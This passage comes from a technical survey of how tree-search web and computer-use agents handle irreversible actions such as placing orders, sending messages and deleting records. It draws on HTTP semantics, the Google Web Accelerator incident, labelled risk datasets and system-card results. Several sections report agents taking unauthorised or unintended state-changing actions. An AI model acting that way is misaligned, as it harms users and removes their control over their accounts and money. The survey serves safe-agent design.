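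The network traffic check is a better backup than speculative backtracking for missed actions. If it detects that the first comment changed data on the server, WebOperator re-roots the tree and never replays the click. Speculative backtracking only matters for missed actions if this check also fails. Backtracking this way mainly protects the agent's place in the search and may have helped with that, although it added only two completed tasks in the ablation study.

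### How other search agents treat state-changing actions

The agent in *Branch-and-Browse* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025) comes close to excluding irreversible actions in one part of its search. While the main search is running, the agent looks at unexplored pages in the background and works out a likely next action. If this is a click on a link with a known address, the agent opens the address in advance. It postpones other actions, such as typing and selecting, until the main search reaches the page. It does this because these actions need a live page, but the rule would also keep the background search from clicking most "Place Order" buttons.

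The main search in the agent by He and colleagues has no rule excluding irreversible actions. Once it reaches the checkout, it treats "Place Order" like any other candidate action. To go back, the agent opens the nearest saved address and replays the remaining actions without checking whether any of them changed data on the server. With GPT-4o, it solved 35.8% of WebArena tasks and averaged 12.4 minutes per successful task, compared with 20.8 minutes for Koh and colleagues' agent. He and colleagues ran their agent on isolated servers and recommend permission controls for live sites.

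In *WebRollback*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested their agent on live sites. After each action, a model judges the new page and decides whether to continue or return to an earlier step. The agent returns by opening that step's address, so it doesn't replay any clicks. This prevents the duplicate orders that replay can cause, but it doesn't stop the agent from placing the first order. Zhang and colleagues say payments and emails need special handling, which they leave to future research.

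The results suggest an agent can do well with less exploration. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model, the agent completed 44.3% of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 39.8% for best-first search and 38.1% for an agent that never rolled back. It returned to earlier pages 3.2 times per task, while best-first search did so 5.3 times. Exploring less should also give an agent fewer chances to press the wrong button, although the experiment didn't measure this.

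*Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows a promising branch, extends it and updates the scores along it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the agent reached 77.3% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks in virtual machines, where human performance is about 72%. The agent does not treat irreversible actions separately. It has to execute all the candidate actions from a state before it can score them, because it compares screenshots of their results.

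Agent Alpha gives each branch the best score found anywhere below it. When Tang and colleagues used the average instead, the success rate with a smaller model fell from 64.3% to 45.4%. Using the best score makes sense if the agent needs only one successful path and someone can reset the machine. On a user's own computer, it would hide damage, because a branch would keep its high score if one continuation succeeded and another deleted the user's files. Returning to earlier states was not fully reliable even in virtual machines, and Tang and colleagues list errors in reconstructing those states among the three main causes of the remaining failures.

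Several newer agents avoid the problem in other ways. *ENVS* (2026) uses search on OSWorld to collect training examples. It describes each branch as a live run with real clicks and typing, and it limits the number of branches per task and per step, whatever the actions do. The coding agent in *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the code repository at each node and restores it when the search returns there. This undoes changes to the repository, but not messages sent outside it.

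Another option is to give up tree search. In *Navigating the Infinite Dynamic Web Space*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that irreversible actions often make backtracking impractical. In their system, one model reviews the agent's past actions and writes a hint, such as a suggestion to go back to the "Marketing" page. The agent then gets there with ordinary clicks. With the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 72B, the agent solved 36.5% of WebArena tasks, slightly more than Branch-and-Browse did with GPT-4o. The agent can still place an order by mistake, but it doesn't execute several alternatives to compare them.

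Among the newer agents, TESSARA has the clearest rule about irreversible actions. Dhulipala, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) built it to write test scripts for websites and describe it in *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing*. TESSARA treats actions such as "Save", "Submit" and "Send", as well as payments and permanent deletions, as commit points. If a later step keeps failing, it goes back through reversible actions to try another route, but at a commit point it stops going back and makes a new plan.

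This resembles re-rooting more than exclusion, because TESSARA executes the commit point when its plan requires it. TESSARA also follows one plan at a time, so it never chooses between "Place Order" and five other branches. None of these newer agents runs a full tree search that excludes irreversible actions.

One of them, *Web$hell* (2026), does suggest how to make re-rooting less wasteful. Its interface saves a copy of each page before an action changes it, so the agent can still read the old page but can't use its buttons. In the shopping example, an agent that had ordered too early could look up the price of standard delivery on the saved page without trying to return to the checkout. It could then tell the user about the £5, or work out whether cancelling was worth the fee.

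### What a success rate leaves out

All these comparisons rely on task success, which counts unwanted side effects only if they affect what the benchmark checks. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that WebArena checks the agent's answer, the page address and selected page content, while OSWorld checks the final state of the machine and its applications. They point out that a final state can look correct even though the agent violated a constraint along the way.

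Suppose the task is to find out how much the user spent in March. The checker compares the agent's answer with the correct amount. An agent that cancels an order while looking for the figure still passes if its answer is right.

Side effects sometimes lower the score. A duplicate forum post can cause a task to fail if the checker looks at the newest post, and an emptied basket can make the rest of a shopping task impossible. Such side effects may be why naive tree search lost tasks on the forum. But the benchmark detects only some side effects, so its scores can't be used to count them.

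The unchanged 51.61% success rate in WebOperator's ablation study is therefore hard to interpret. It would be the same whether destruction handling did nothing or prevented dozens of unwanted posts and votes that no checker tested for. It does give some information about the opposite error, because an agent that wastes steps avoiding harmless buttons will finish fewer tasks.

The checkers also make mistakes about the tasks. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found 23 of these verdicts wrong. On WebArena, the checker had rejected an acceptable result in 5 of 23 runs. Errors of this size could easily hide or create a difference of four tasks. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't show how often passing runs had also done damage.

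Side effects would be fairly easy to measure directly on a self-hosted site. The operator could compare the site's database before and after each run and list every change the task didn't require. In the shopping example, this would reveal a duplicate order, a cancelled order or the wrong delivery option, even if the checker tested only whether the three items had been bought.

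## Checks of simple rules: HTTP methods and button labels

WebOperator decides whether to defer a click based on the page element's type and label. After the click, it checks this guess against the requests the browser sent. The label rule and the traffic check take little compute because neither needs a model, but both depend on websites following conventions. The traffic check relies on those of HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use to exchange data.

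### What an HTTP method promises

When a user clicks a link or submits a form, the browser usually sends the server a request. The request contains an address, a method indicating the kind of operation requested, and sometimes content, such as form fields. For example, opening an old order might send "GET /orders/17", while placing a new one might send "POST /orders" with the delivery option in the content.

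*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard also known as RFC 9110, calls a method safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the browser does not request a change on the server. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE are safe. PUT, which replaces a record, and DELETE are unsafe but idempotent. PATCH, which edits part of a record, and POST are neither safe nor idempotent.

These definitions describe what the browser requests, and the server may do more. Most servers log every request, and clicking an advertisement often charges the advertiser even though the request counts as safe. Under the standard, the browser isn't accountable for effects it didn't request, but those effects can still be irreversible, such as the deletion of a record.

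The site's owner is responsible for keeping safe methods harmless, and the protocol does not enforce this. Fielding gives the example of editing software that puts the action in the address, as in "page?do=delete". The owner must block the deletion when the request uses a safe method, because programs that open every link would otherwise trigger it.

It is also hard to tell from a request's method whether the agent can undo the change. Adding a can to the basket and placing an order are usually both POST requests. Fielding notes that a DELETE request may undo an earlier PUT, and that the server may or may not destroy the underlying data when it handles a DELETE.

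After a lost connection, a program should not automatically repeat a POST request unless it can determine that repeating it is harmless or that the server never applied the original. This is the most relevant advice for a search that backtracks by replaying clicks, because naive replay repeats POST requests without determining either.

### WebOperator's two rules

Before an action runs, the program by Dihan and colleagues works through the following list and stops at the first line that applies:

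1. The user is not logged in: pass the action.
2. The action is a click on something other than a button, such as a link: pass it.
3. The button's label suggests navigation or a passing effect, such as "back", "search", "refresh" or "export": pass it.
4. The button is disabled or opens a pop-up: pass it.
5. The action is a click on any other button: flag it.
6. The action types text and presses Enter, which often submits a form: flag it.
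7. The action is anything else, such as scrolling, choosing from a drop-down list or opening an address: pass it.

After the action, the program examines the network traffic that the action triggered. If it finds a POST, PUT, DELETE or PATCH request, it treats the change as confirmed and re-roots the tree. If it finds only GET requests, it treats the action as harmless.

For a logged-in customer, "Place Order" reaches line 5, and the POST request then confirms the flag. But many shops let customers order as guests, and many contact forms send messages without a login. Line 1 passes both. If the program looks for the words in line 3 anywhere in a label, it also passes "Back this project" on a crowdfunding site. Line 7 passes a drop-down list that saves a new setting as soon as the user picks it.

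The list is also unnecessarily strict about searches. If an agent types a product name and clicks "Search", the program allows the click at line 3, but if the agent presses Enter instead, the program flags the same search at line 6.

### What the 37% figure measures

On WebArena, the traffic check confirmed about 37% of the actions that the label rule had flagged. Dihan and colleagues call the label rule useful but not very precise. They kept it simple to keep the search fast, and they expect a more precise rule would need a model to predict an action's effects.

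The rule can still be useful at a rate of 37%. If one in ten of the confirmed changes is irreversible, a flagged action has a 3.7% chance of being irreversible, well above the 1% threshold for exclusion in the shopping example.

The bigger problem is that 37% measures how often two rules agree. Dihan and colleagues describe the traffic check as "definitive", but it is also a heuristic, and because it makes mistakes, the true rate could be higher or lower. The comparison leaves out the map site, where any flag would have been a false alarm. It also covers only flagged actions that the agent executed, because an action waiting in the frontier sends no traffic.

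The figure doesn't measure how many changes the label rule misses. Suppose an agent executes 1,000 actions, the label rule flags 100, and the traffic check confirms 37 of those. The confirmation rate is 37% whether the other 900 actions changed nothing, meaning the rule caught every change, or 37 of them changed something, meaning it caught only half.

Comparing database records would reveal the misses too, if the tester did it for every action the label rule passes and included data stored in the browser. The comparison would also show how often the traffic check is wrong.

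### Where the rules fail

The next table shows typical cases for a logged-in user. Sites differ, so the requests are examples of what a site might send.

| Action | Request | Flagged before? | Confirmed after? | Changes persistent state? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Click the "Place Order" button | POST | yes | yes | yes |
| Click a "Delete" link that runs a script | POST | no | yes | yes |
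| Click a plain "Delete" link | GET | no | no | yes |
| Click "Clear notes", where the notes are stored in the browser | none | yes | no | yes |
| Type a search and press Enter | GET | yes | no | no |
| Click "Apply filters" | POST | yes | yes | no |
| Click an ordinary link on a page that reports clicks | GET, then POST | no | yes | only a log entry |

Both rules misclassify the plain "Delete" link and "Apply filters". For the notes, the label rule is right, but the traffic check overrides it. A script can change cookies and other data stored in the browser without sending a request, so WebOperator would keep the old tree even though the notes are gone.

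Chat services create a similar gap. Many send messages over a WebSocket, a connection that the browser opens with a GET request and keeps open. A message sent this way produces no POST request.

Logging out can disable the label rule. Dihan and colleagues list it as a destructive action, but on many sites "Log out" is a plain link, so both rules allow it. The agent then loses access to the user's pages. If the program updates the user's status, line 1 also allows every later action, including a guest order. The traffic check may detect the order, but only after the shop has received it.

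Needless confirmations mostly come from sites that use POST for reading. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026) explain in *The HTTP QUERY Method* that sites do this because a long search may not fit in a URL and because URLs are more likely than request content to be logged. They add that an observer can't tell that such a request is a harmless search without knowing the particular server.

GraphQL, a widely used language for requesting data, has the same problem. Sites commonly send both its reads ("queries") and its writes ("mutations") by POST to a single address, so a program can tell them apart by the request's content but not by its method.

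Analytics can damage the search more than a single misjudged filter. If a page reports every click by POST, the traffic check counts every click as a confirmed change, and WebOperator empties the frontier each time. The agent can then choose only among proposals for the current page and cannot backtrack. Three such clicks could also reduce the frontier's limit from four to one, unless the program's minimum is higher.

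Some of this traffic doesn't need a click. According to http.dev's *HTTP Methods*, scripts in rare cases send requests with methods such as PUT and PATCH while Google's crawler is rendering a page. A program could remove much of the analytics traffic by ignoring requests to other companies' servers, but it would also miss payments, which shops often send to another company's server.

To fix this, Reschke and colleagues propose a new method, QUERY, which carries its input in the request's content, as POST does, but is explicitly safe and idempotent. QUERY became a proposed standard in June 2026 and is the first new standard method since PATCH in 2010, according to InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026). It would remove many needless confirmations, but only on sites that adopt it.

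*The Safe Response Header Field* (IETF, 1998), an earlier attempt to label harmless POST requests, had little effect. It defined a label that a server could include in its response to indicate that repeating the request was safe. The label could therefore have helped an agent decide whether to repeat an action, but not whether to try it for the first time. The IETF, which publishes these standards, reclassified the specification as historic in 2021.

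New methods also affect whether the traffic check should list safe methods or suspicious ones. WebOperator's list of four suspicious methods correctly leaves QUERY unflagged, whereas a list of safe methods written before 2026 would flag it. But WebOperator's list omits rarer methods such as COPY, which IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014) marks as unsafe. Keeping a list of safe methods up to date is more cautious, because its errors cause needless flags rather than missed changes.

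### Deletion links and the Google Web Accelerator

Users lost data to Google's Web Accelerator, a program released in 2005 that treated links as harmless. It sped up browsing by prefetching, or loading the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. Gruber (2005) complained about the wasted page loads and compared prefetching to ordering everything on a takeaway menu and then deciding what to eat. The comparison would also apply to a tree search that executes every candidate.

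On 6 May 2005, Jason Fried reported in *Google Web Accelerator* that users of Backpack, a web application made by 37signals, had seen their pages disappear. The company traced this to Google's accelerator, which was opening every link on a page, including links such as "delete this". Some sites used a script to ask "Are you sure?" before a deletion, but the accelerator ignored the script and opened the link anyway. 37signals then added code to block this prefetching.

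The accelerator ran in the user's own browser, so it could open links that outsiders never see. The same day, Willison (2005) wrote in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that it loaded links inside password-protected applications. A web agent working in a user's account can also open such links.

The evidence is good but not perfect. One reader of Jason Fried's post wrote that the accelerator had deleted sales leads from a company database, and another that it kept signing them out of their webmail. But a third had tested pages with deletion links and lost nothing. A fourth suspected that the accelerator had wrongly stored users' pages and shown them to other people, and that someone had then clicked "Delete" by hand. Bicking later complained in *Google at it again* that a new version was opening "delete this" and "logout" links again.

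Developers disagreed about who was to blame. Under the standard of the time, GET "should not" do anything except retrieve data, and some developers had read this as permission to make exceptions behind a login. Site owners "must" now block unsafe actions requested through a safe method, which is a stricter rule. Sites have also had two decades to fix their links, so we can't infer from the episode how many deletion links still work by GET.

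The background search in *Branch-and-Browse* nevertheless opens links in advance, as the accelerator did. If opening one of these links deletes a record, the agent has deleted it without choosing to.

WebOperator has a similar weakness in a step meant to prevent errors. When the model proposes opening an address, the program first checks that the address is valid by loading it in a second tab, using the same login. Using a second tab protects the page in the first tab but not the server, although Dihan and colleagues write that closing the second tab leaves the main environment unchanged. The page descriptions given to the model include link addresses, so it could propose the address of a "Delete" link. The validity check would then delete the record, bypassing any confirmation script, before the action joined the frontier.

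### Holding a request before it leaves the browser

The traffic check can't prevent an order, because it reads the method of a request that the browser has already sent. A program could intercept the request instead. WebOperator runs on BrowserGym, which controls the browser through a library called Playwright. This library lets a program pause a request, inspect it, and then release it, cancel it or supply a made-up response. WebOperator only monitors its traffic, but an agent that held requests could work like this:

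1. The agent clicks "Place Order", and the browser prepares a POST request.
2. The program pauses the request before it leaves the browser.
3. If the agent is still searching, the program cancels the request and records that the click would have changed something.
4. If the agent has finished searching and chosen this action, the program releases the request once.

In the shopping example, the paused request would probably include the choice of express delivery. The program could show that choice to the user before releasing the request, or let the search go back and choose standard delivery. Pausing requests would also catch a "Delete" link whose script sends a POST request, which the label rule misses. It would still let through deletions sent as plain GET requests, and it would need separate handling for WebSocket messages and data stored in the browser.

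Holding every POST request would break a lot of harmless browsing. A search sent by POST would return no results, and a page that loads its content through GraphQL might stay empty. The agent also couldn't log in, because login forms normally use POST.

Cancelling a request can also leave the page in a misleading state. Some pages display a new comment before the server has accepted it, so the agent might conclude that it has posted the comment. Other pages disable the button and show "Processing" until a reply arrives. The program would have to reload the page after each cancelled request, and reloading discards temporary state such as the chosen delivery option.

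Supplying a made-up response only postpones the problem. The page might show that the order succeeded, but the basket on the server would still be full, and the order history wouldn't list the order. From then on, the agent's exploration would mix real pages with an invented one.

Keeping a request paused until the search finishes is also risky because many sites give each form a token that expires or works only once, and the price or stock may change in the meantime. It is usually better to cancel the request and click the button again at the end, although the agent should then check that the new request matches the one it approved.

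The hardest case is a change the search needs in order to continue. If the basket starts empty, the agent can't reach the checkout until the server accepts a POST request that adds a can. A program that holds this request stops the search at its first useful step. To release it and still hold the order, the program has to work out what each request means from its address and content. A designer can write rules for this on a familiar shop, where adding a can might always use the address "/basket/add". On an unfamiliar shop, the program still has to infer what the action would do, as it would before the click, but it can also use the request's contents as evidence.

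## Labelled datasets: how well models judge the consequences of an action

Before an agent clicks on something on an unfamiliar shopping site, a program can ask a language model what the click would do. Researchers test these predictions by comparing them with labels that people gave each action based on its consequences. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,939 labelled actions from 193 real websites for this purpose.

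### How people labelled the actions

WebGuard uses three labels:

- SAFE: trivial effects that don't change the site's state, such as those of using the search bar or typing a review without submitting it.
- LOW: minor, reversible consequences for the user alone, such as those of adding an item to the basket, changing the language or logging out.
- HIGH: significant or irreversible consequences, which may affect other people or carry legal or financial risk. Examples are sending an email, posting a public review, scheduling a test drive and deleting an account.

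Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each website looking for every action that changes its state. If a button only worked once a form was complete, they filled in the form first. They executed an action only when its risk was unclear, so many labels record an annotator's careful prediction rather than an observed effect. Three reviewers then checked the labels and went back to the website in ambiguous cases.

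The dataset counted any action that an annotator left unlabelled as SAFE. If the annotator overlooked a "Delete" link, a model that flags it is marked wrong. Such errors hardly matter when models miss half of the serious actions, but they would matter a lot in certifying a detector for the 1% threshold in the shopping example, because the labels might be wrong about as often as the detector.

Zheng and colleagues set aside 1,982 actions for training and divided the rest into four test sets:

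- Cross-Action: 495 new actions, mostly on websites that also appear in the training data.
- Cross-Website: 650 actions on new websites of a familiar kind.
- Cross-Domain: 1,669 actions on social and entertainment websites, which are absent from the training data.
- Long-Tail: 143 actions on 15 websites with little traffic.

Each model received the label definitions, the proposed action and the page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements. The main measures are accuracy over all three labels and separate recall for HIGH and LOW actions. For a search, recall of HIGH actions matters most, and it can be low even when accuracy is relatively high. GPT-4o had the best accuracy of any untrained model on the Cross-Domain set, 69.2%, but recognised only 41.3% of the HIGH actions there.

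### What the models of 2025 missed

The next table shows the percentage of HIGH actions that each model recognised. For models tested with both kinds of input, it gives the better result.

| Model | Long-Tail | Cross-Domain | Cross-Website | Cross-Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.0 | 66.3 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0 | 41.3 | 54.5 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.0 | 40.5 | 58.5 | 47.1 |
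| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 42.0 | 38.1 | 51.2 | 47.9 |
| o3 | 31.2 | 38.7 | 50.8 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0 | 22.3 | 21.1 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on WebGuard | 86.0 | 66.8 | 90.2 | 83.2 |

These scores are out of date, since much stronger models have replaced all of the large commercial ones tested. Most of the tested models missed about half of the HIGH actions or more when given only a prompt.

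GPT-4o-mini seems to be an exception, but it probably caught more HIGH actions by overusing the label. In the same Cross-Action test, it recognised 78.2% of HIGH actions but only 6.5% of LOW ones. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often models wrongly label actions HIGH, but their percentages for the Long-Tail set fit 50 HIGH, 70 LOW and 23 SAFE actions, so we can calculate an upper limit. With one kind of input, GPT-4o-mini mislabelled 68 of the 93 LOW and SAFE actions. If it labelled all 68 HIGH, a search that excluded actions labelled HIGH would have lost 73% of the actions it could have explored. For the trained Qwen model, the limit is 15 of 93, or 16%.

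Reasoning before answering didn't help the models catch serious actions. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more accurate in seven of eight tests, but it recognised fewer HIGH actions in six of them and more in one. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has no non-reasoning version to compare it with, and its results against GPT-4o were mixed.

Training helped far more. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model that reads screenshots, it raised recall of HIGH actions from about 20% to 76% over all four sets. The trained model did worst on the set of unfamiliar domains, which include the social sites where people post and send messages. With the costs assumed in the formal arguments, searching becomes worthwhile at a recall of about 83%, which the trained model reaches on every set except the unfamiliar domains. Zheng and colleagues call even 95% intolerable where money or legal commitments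 are at stake.

### False alarms that cut off a branch

Zheng and colleagues also describe two recurring false alarms, one of which occurs at intermediate steps of a serious task. In their example, an agent filling in a US passport application proposes to tick a box acknowledging the privacy terms. This commits the user to nothing until the agent clicks "Submit", so the correct label is SAFE. The model answered LOW, although it had been instructed to judge only the single step and ignore the risk of the overall task.

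The other kind of false alarm involves buttons that sound final. A model labelled a click on "Checkout" HIGH, although the click only opened the next page of a booking.

The effect of a false alarm on a search depends on what the excluded action leads to. In the shopping example, wrongly excluding "Open wish list" loses one unpromising page, but wrongly excluding "Checkout" loses the whole comparison, because the delivery options appear only on the page that button opens. The value *V* of exploring a harmless action therefore varies widely within one search, and an average of 5 pence badly understates it for "Checkout".

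The agent could still commit to clicking "Checkout" and make the next page the new root of its search. It could then compare delivery options, but it would needlessly discard untried branches from the basket, such as the voucher page.

The passport box causes no problem if the search excludes only HIGH actions. If it excludes LOW actions too, the search can't tick the box, which the site requires before it shows the rest of the form. Deferral is milder, but an agent that tries every safe link before ticking the box may leave the page and lose the text it has already entered.

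Zheng and colleagues attribute the "Checkout" error to the model's reliance on surface cues such as the label. The same reliance may also lead a model to treat a "Continue" button as safe when clicking it submits the order.

### Why a risk label is not a reversibility label

Even a perfect risk label would omit some information that a search needs. The table compares WebGuard's labels for some of its examples with what matters for backtracking.

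| Action | Label | Changes persistent state? | Can the agent restore the earlier state? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type a review without submitting it | SAFE | usually not | yes |
| Add an item to the basket | LOW | yes | yes, by removing it |
| Log out | LOW | yes | only if it can log in again |
| Schedule a test drive | HIGH | yes | no, but it can usually cancel |
| Send an email | HIGH | yes | no |

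Suppose a search excludes HIGH actions and freely explores the rest. It adds a can of peaches to the basket in one branch, goes back, and adds a can of pears in another. Both clicks are correctly labelled LOW, but unless the agent removed the peaches first, the basket in the second branch now contains both cans. The total is wrong, and the order may qualify for free delivery when it shouldn't, so the search can't compare the two branches accurately. If the agent then commits to the second branch, the user pays for the peaches as well.

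Excluding LOW actions as well would prevent this, but then the agent couldn't fill a basket at all. A search must establish separately whether an action changes persistent state and whether the agent can restore that state. If both are true, the search can explore the action and undo it before trying another branch. The LOW label doesn't establish whether the agent can restore the state, because an agent that started in an open session and has no password can't undo logging out.

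Combining LOW and HIGH into one class gives a rough label for the state-changing actions that WebOperator tries to detect. The recall figures above don't apply to this combined class, because a model that labels sending an email LOW misses a HIGH action but still identifies a state change.

### Asking people about reversibility directly

Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), a team at Apple and the University of Washington, had already separated the two questions for mobile apps. For *From Interaction to Impact*, they ran workshops with 12 specialists to classify the effects of an agent's actions on a phone. Their initial scheme had three degrees of reversibility: undone at once, undone in several steps, or irreversible without outside help. The specialists found this too simple and added two more. Some actions are reversible only for a limited time, such as sending a message that can be retracted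 within two minutes. Others become harder to reverse at each stage, such as placing an order, which is harder to undo once it ships.

The classification also has separate categories for what remains after an action is undone, which is close to compensability, and for whether repeating the action has a further effect, which is close to idempotence. Impact is a separate rating based on how much control people want. It is minimal if they would let the agent proceed, moderate if they would want to confirm the action, and significant if they would want to do it themselves.

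Fifteen participants then recorded 250 sequences of actions in real apps, choosing actions with consequences. Annotators rated 73.2% of the usable recordings as having at least moderate impact, compared with 7.8% of a sample from AndroidControl and 1.9% of one from MoTIF, two existing datasets of phone use. A test on ordinary browsing data would therefore include few of the actions a detector is meant to catch.

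Two annotators working independently gave the same impact rating 95.0% of the time, but chose the same degree of reversibility only 55.5% of the time. People seem to agree much more on when they want to be asked than on how an action can be undone. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to train a reversibility detector, though perhaps less than it looks, because the agreement rate counts all disagreements equally. A search depends far more on whether the agent can undo an action at all than on whether undoing it takes one step or several.

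The models of the time did poorly on both questions. The best scores were 58.4% for impact, by GPT-4 with screenshots, and 67.1% for reversibility, by Apple's Ferret-UI. Most of the recordings in the reversibility test came from the two browsing datasets, so a model could raise its score on that test by favouring the most common answer.

Zhang and colleagues found that models often overestimated impact. For example, GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's empty history as significant. In WebGuard, most models rated actions labelled HIGH too low. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests differed. The phone recordings in Zhang and colleagues' test showed the whole sequence up to the final tap, and most prompts included the full list of possible consequences, which may have encouraged the models to find some. WebGuard's prompts showed one page and one click.

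### Results with models of 2026

Newer tests use stronger models, but they mostly cover whether an action is appropriate for the task, not whether the agent can undo it. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) contains 324 desktop actions that people labelled as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The best detector labelled 79.9% of them correctly, but did much worse on actions from tasks where the researchers had planted hazards such as conflicting files.

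In this dataset, an action is unsafe if it has serious side effects beyond what the task requires. If the user has asked for an order, clicking "Place Order" at the right moment is allowed. This definition makes sense for an agent that takes one action at a time, but a search that used it would explore the click as one candidate among five.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) comes closer to testing reversibility. Ten models read 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action, and chose whether to act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Twelve pairs of scenarios differ mainly in whether the action can be undone. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a folder, and the proposed action is either to move a picture to the Trash, where it stays for 30 days, or to delete it permanently.

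All the models acted less often when the action was irreversible. The drop ranged from 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, so some models reacted only weakly. These figures are rough because the 12 pairs cover only three kinds of situation and some pairs differ in more than reversibility.

The next table compares some of the models with the majority view of three human annotators across all scenarios, including those where reversibility wasn't the issue.

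| Model | Acted where the annotators would not | Held back where they would act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

The annotators were computer-science students who often disagreed, so these aren't strictly error rates. The models differed much more in how often they acted too freely than in how often they were too cautious. If the same holds for web pages, choosing a more careful model as the detector could prevent many misses while adding only a modest number of needless exclusions.

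The models responded most strongly to whether the user had asked for the action. When the instruction no longer requested it, every model's rate of acting fell by at least 78 points. This is sensible, but it could mislead a search. In the shopping example the user did ask for an order, so a model asked "May the agent do this?" might well approve "Place Order" while express delivery is still selected. Asking "Could the agent undo this if another option turned out better?" is safer.

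Written rules also help. When Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit policy, they chose correctly between acting and asking in at least 97% of cases, averaged over the two kinds of case. A designer could therefore give the detector a rule that no action may submit an order while the agent is still comparing options. The test gave the models the relevant facts in words, but on a real page the model must still work out that "Continue" submits the order.

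Models were less careful when they acted than when they judged actions. In Pochampally's simulated tool tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped to ask the user in 4.2% of runs, although it had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments on the same scenarios. The two tests differed in several respects, so the cause is unclear, but every model changed in the same direction. This is a reason to ask the detector about each candidate action in a separate query instead of relying on the agent to propose only safe actions.

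A separate question works best if the model can see the relevant facts. *SEAM* (2026) describes an experiment that paused agents on the last page before a submission and asked them whether to submit or stop. The question reduced harmful submissions by 5 to 12 points and lowered scores on harmless tasks by less than 3 points. When the fact that made the submission harmful was on the page, the reduction was 17 to 27 points. When the agent had read that fact several steps earlier, in an email, the question had almost no effect. In a search, such a fact might be a notice that a ticket is non-refundable, shown two pages before the "Pay" button. The program could save such notices as the agent encounters them and include them in the question.

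### How often OpenAI's agents ask first

AI companies also train their agents to stop before consequential actions. In its 2025 system card for the browser agent o3 Operator, OpenAI said it aimed for the agent to ask the user before finalising any action that affects the state of the world, such as a purchase or an email. Such training resembles a detector for irreversible actions built into the agent.

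OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores for such confirmations during computer use. The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for confirmations in general. The older GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher on all three, at 1.00, 1.00 and 0.94. OpenAI doesn't define the score or report how often the models ask needlessly. If the score is the share of required confirmations that the model asked for, GPT-5.6 Sol skipped about one in 50 before financial transactions and one in 14 in general.

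Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported what agents did in simulated workplaces. The tests were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and files or accounts that were easy to confuse. Some runs included a confirmation policy, a written instruction about when to ask for confirmation. Users get this policy by default.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
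| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Any unintended outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any unintended outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for confirming financial transactions in one test, but in another it made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of cases, even with a written policy. The difference probably reflects how hard the cases were, and the higher score is an unreliable basis for estimating misses on unfamiliar websites. The policy prevented most of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions, which fits Pochampally's finding about explicit rules, though GPT-6 Astra depended less on it.

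A model that asks before making purchases or sending messages can still make irreversible changes that look like routine work. OpenAI separately tested whether models avoid overwriting changes a user has made to files in the meantime. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, slightly below its predecessor's 0.88, and only 0.44 when it also had to complete the task correctly.

An agent that reliably asks the user before ordering would also prevent unapproved orders during a search, but it might ask in several branches, and if the user agreed to the first request, the comparison would end too early. Instead of passing these requests to the user, the program could use them to identify actions to exclude from the search.

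## Audits of tool catalogues: allowlists and declared labels

Many agents act by calling tools instead of clicking on pages. A tool is a named function with defined inputs, such as "delete_record(17)". Before the agent runs, a person can review the tools and put those that only read data on an allowlist. The search then branches only on listed tools, and the agent calls the others only when it commits to an action. Treating every unlisted tool as forbidden is called default-deny.

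Suppose the shop in our example offers five tools: "view_basket", "list_delivery_options", "add_to_basket", "set_delivery" and "place_order". The allowlist contains the first two. The search can compare delivery prices without entering the checkout, and nobody has to guess what a "Continue" button does. The agent then sets the delivery option and places the order once. But if the basket starts empty, the search can't fill it. Holding every POST request causes the same problem. The shop could solve this with a read-only tool that quotes the total for any basket and delivery option. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) recommends such quotes for checking a budget before doing anything irreversible.

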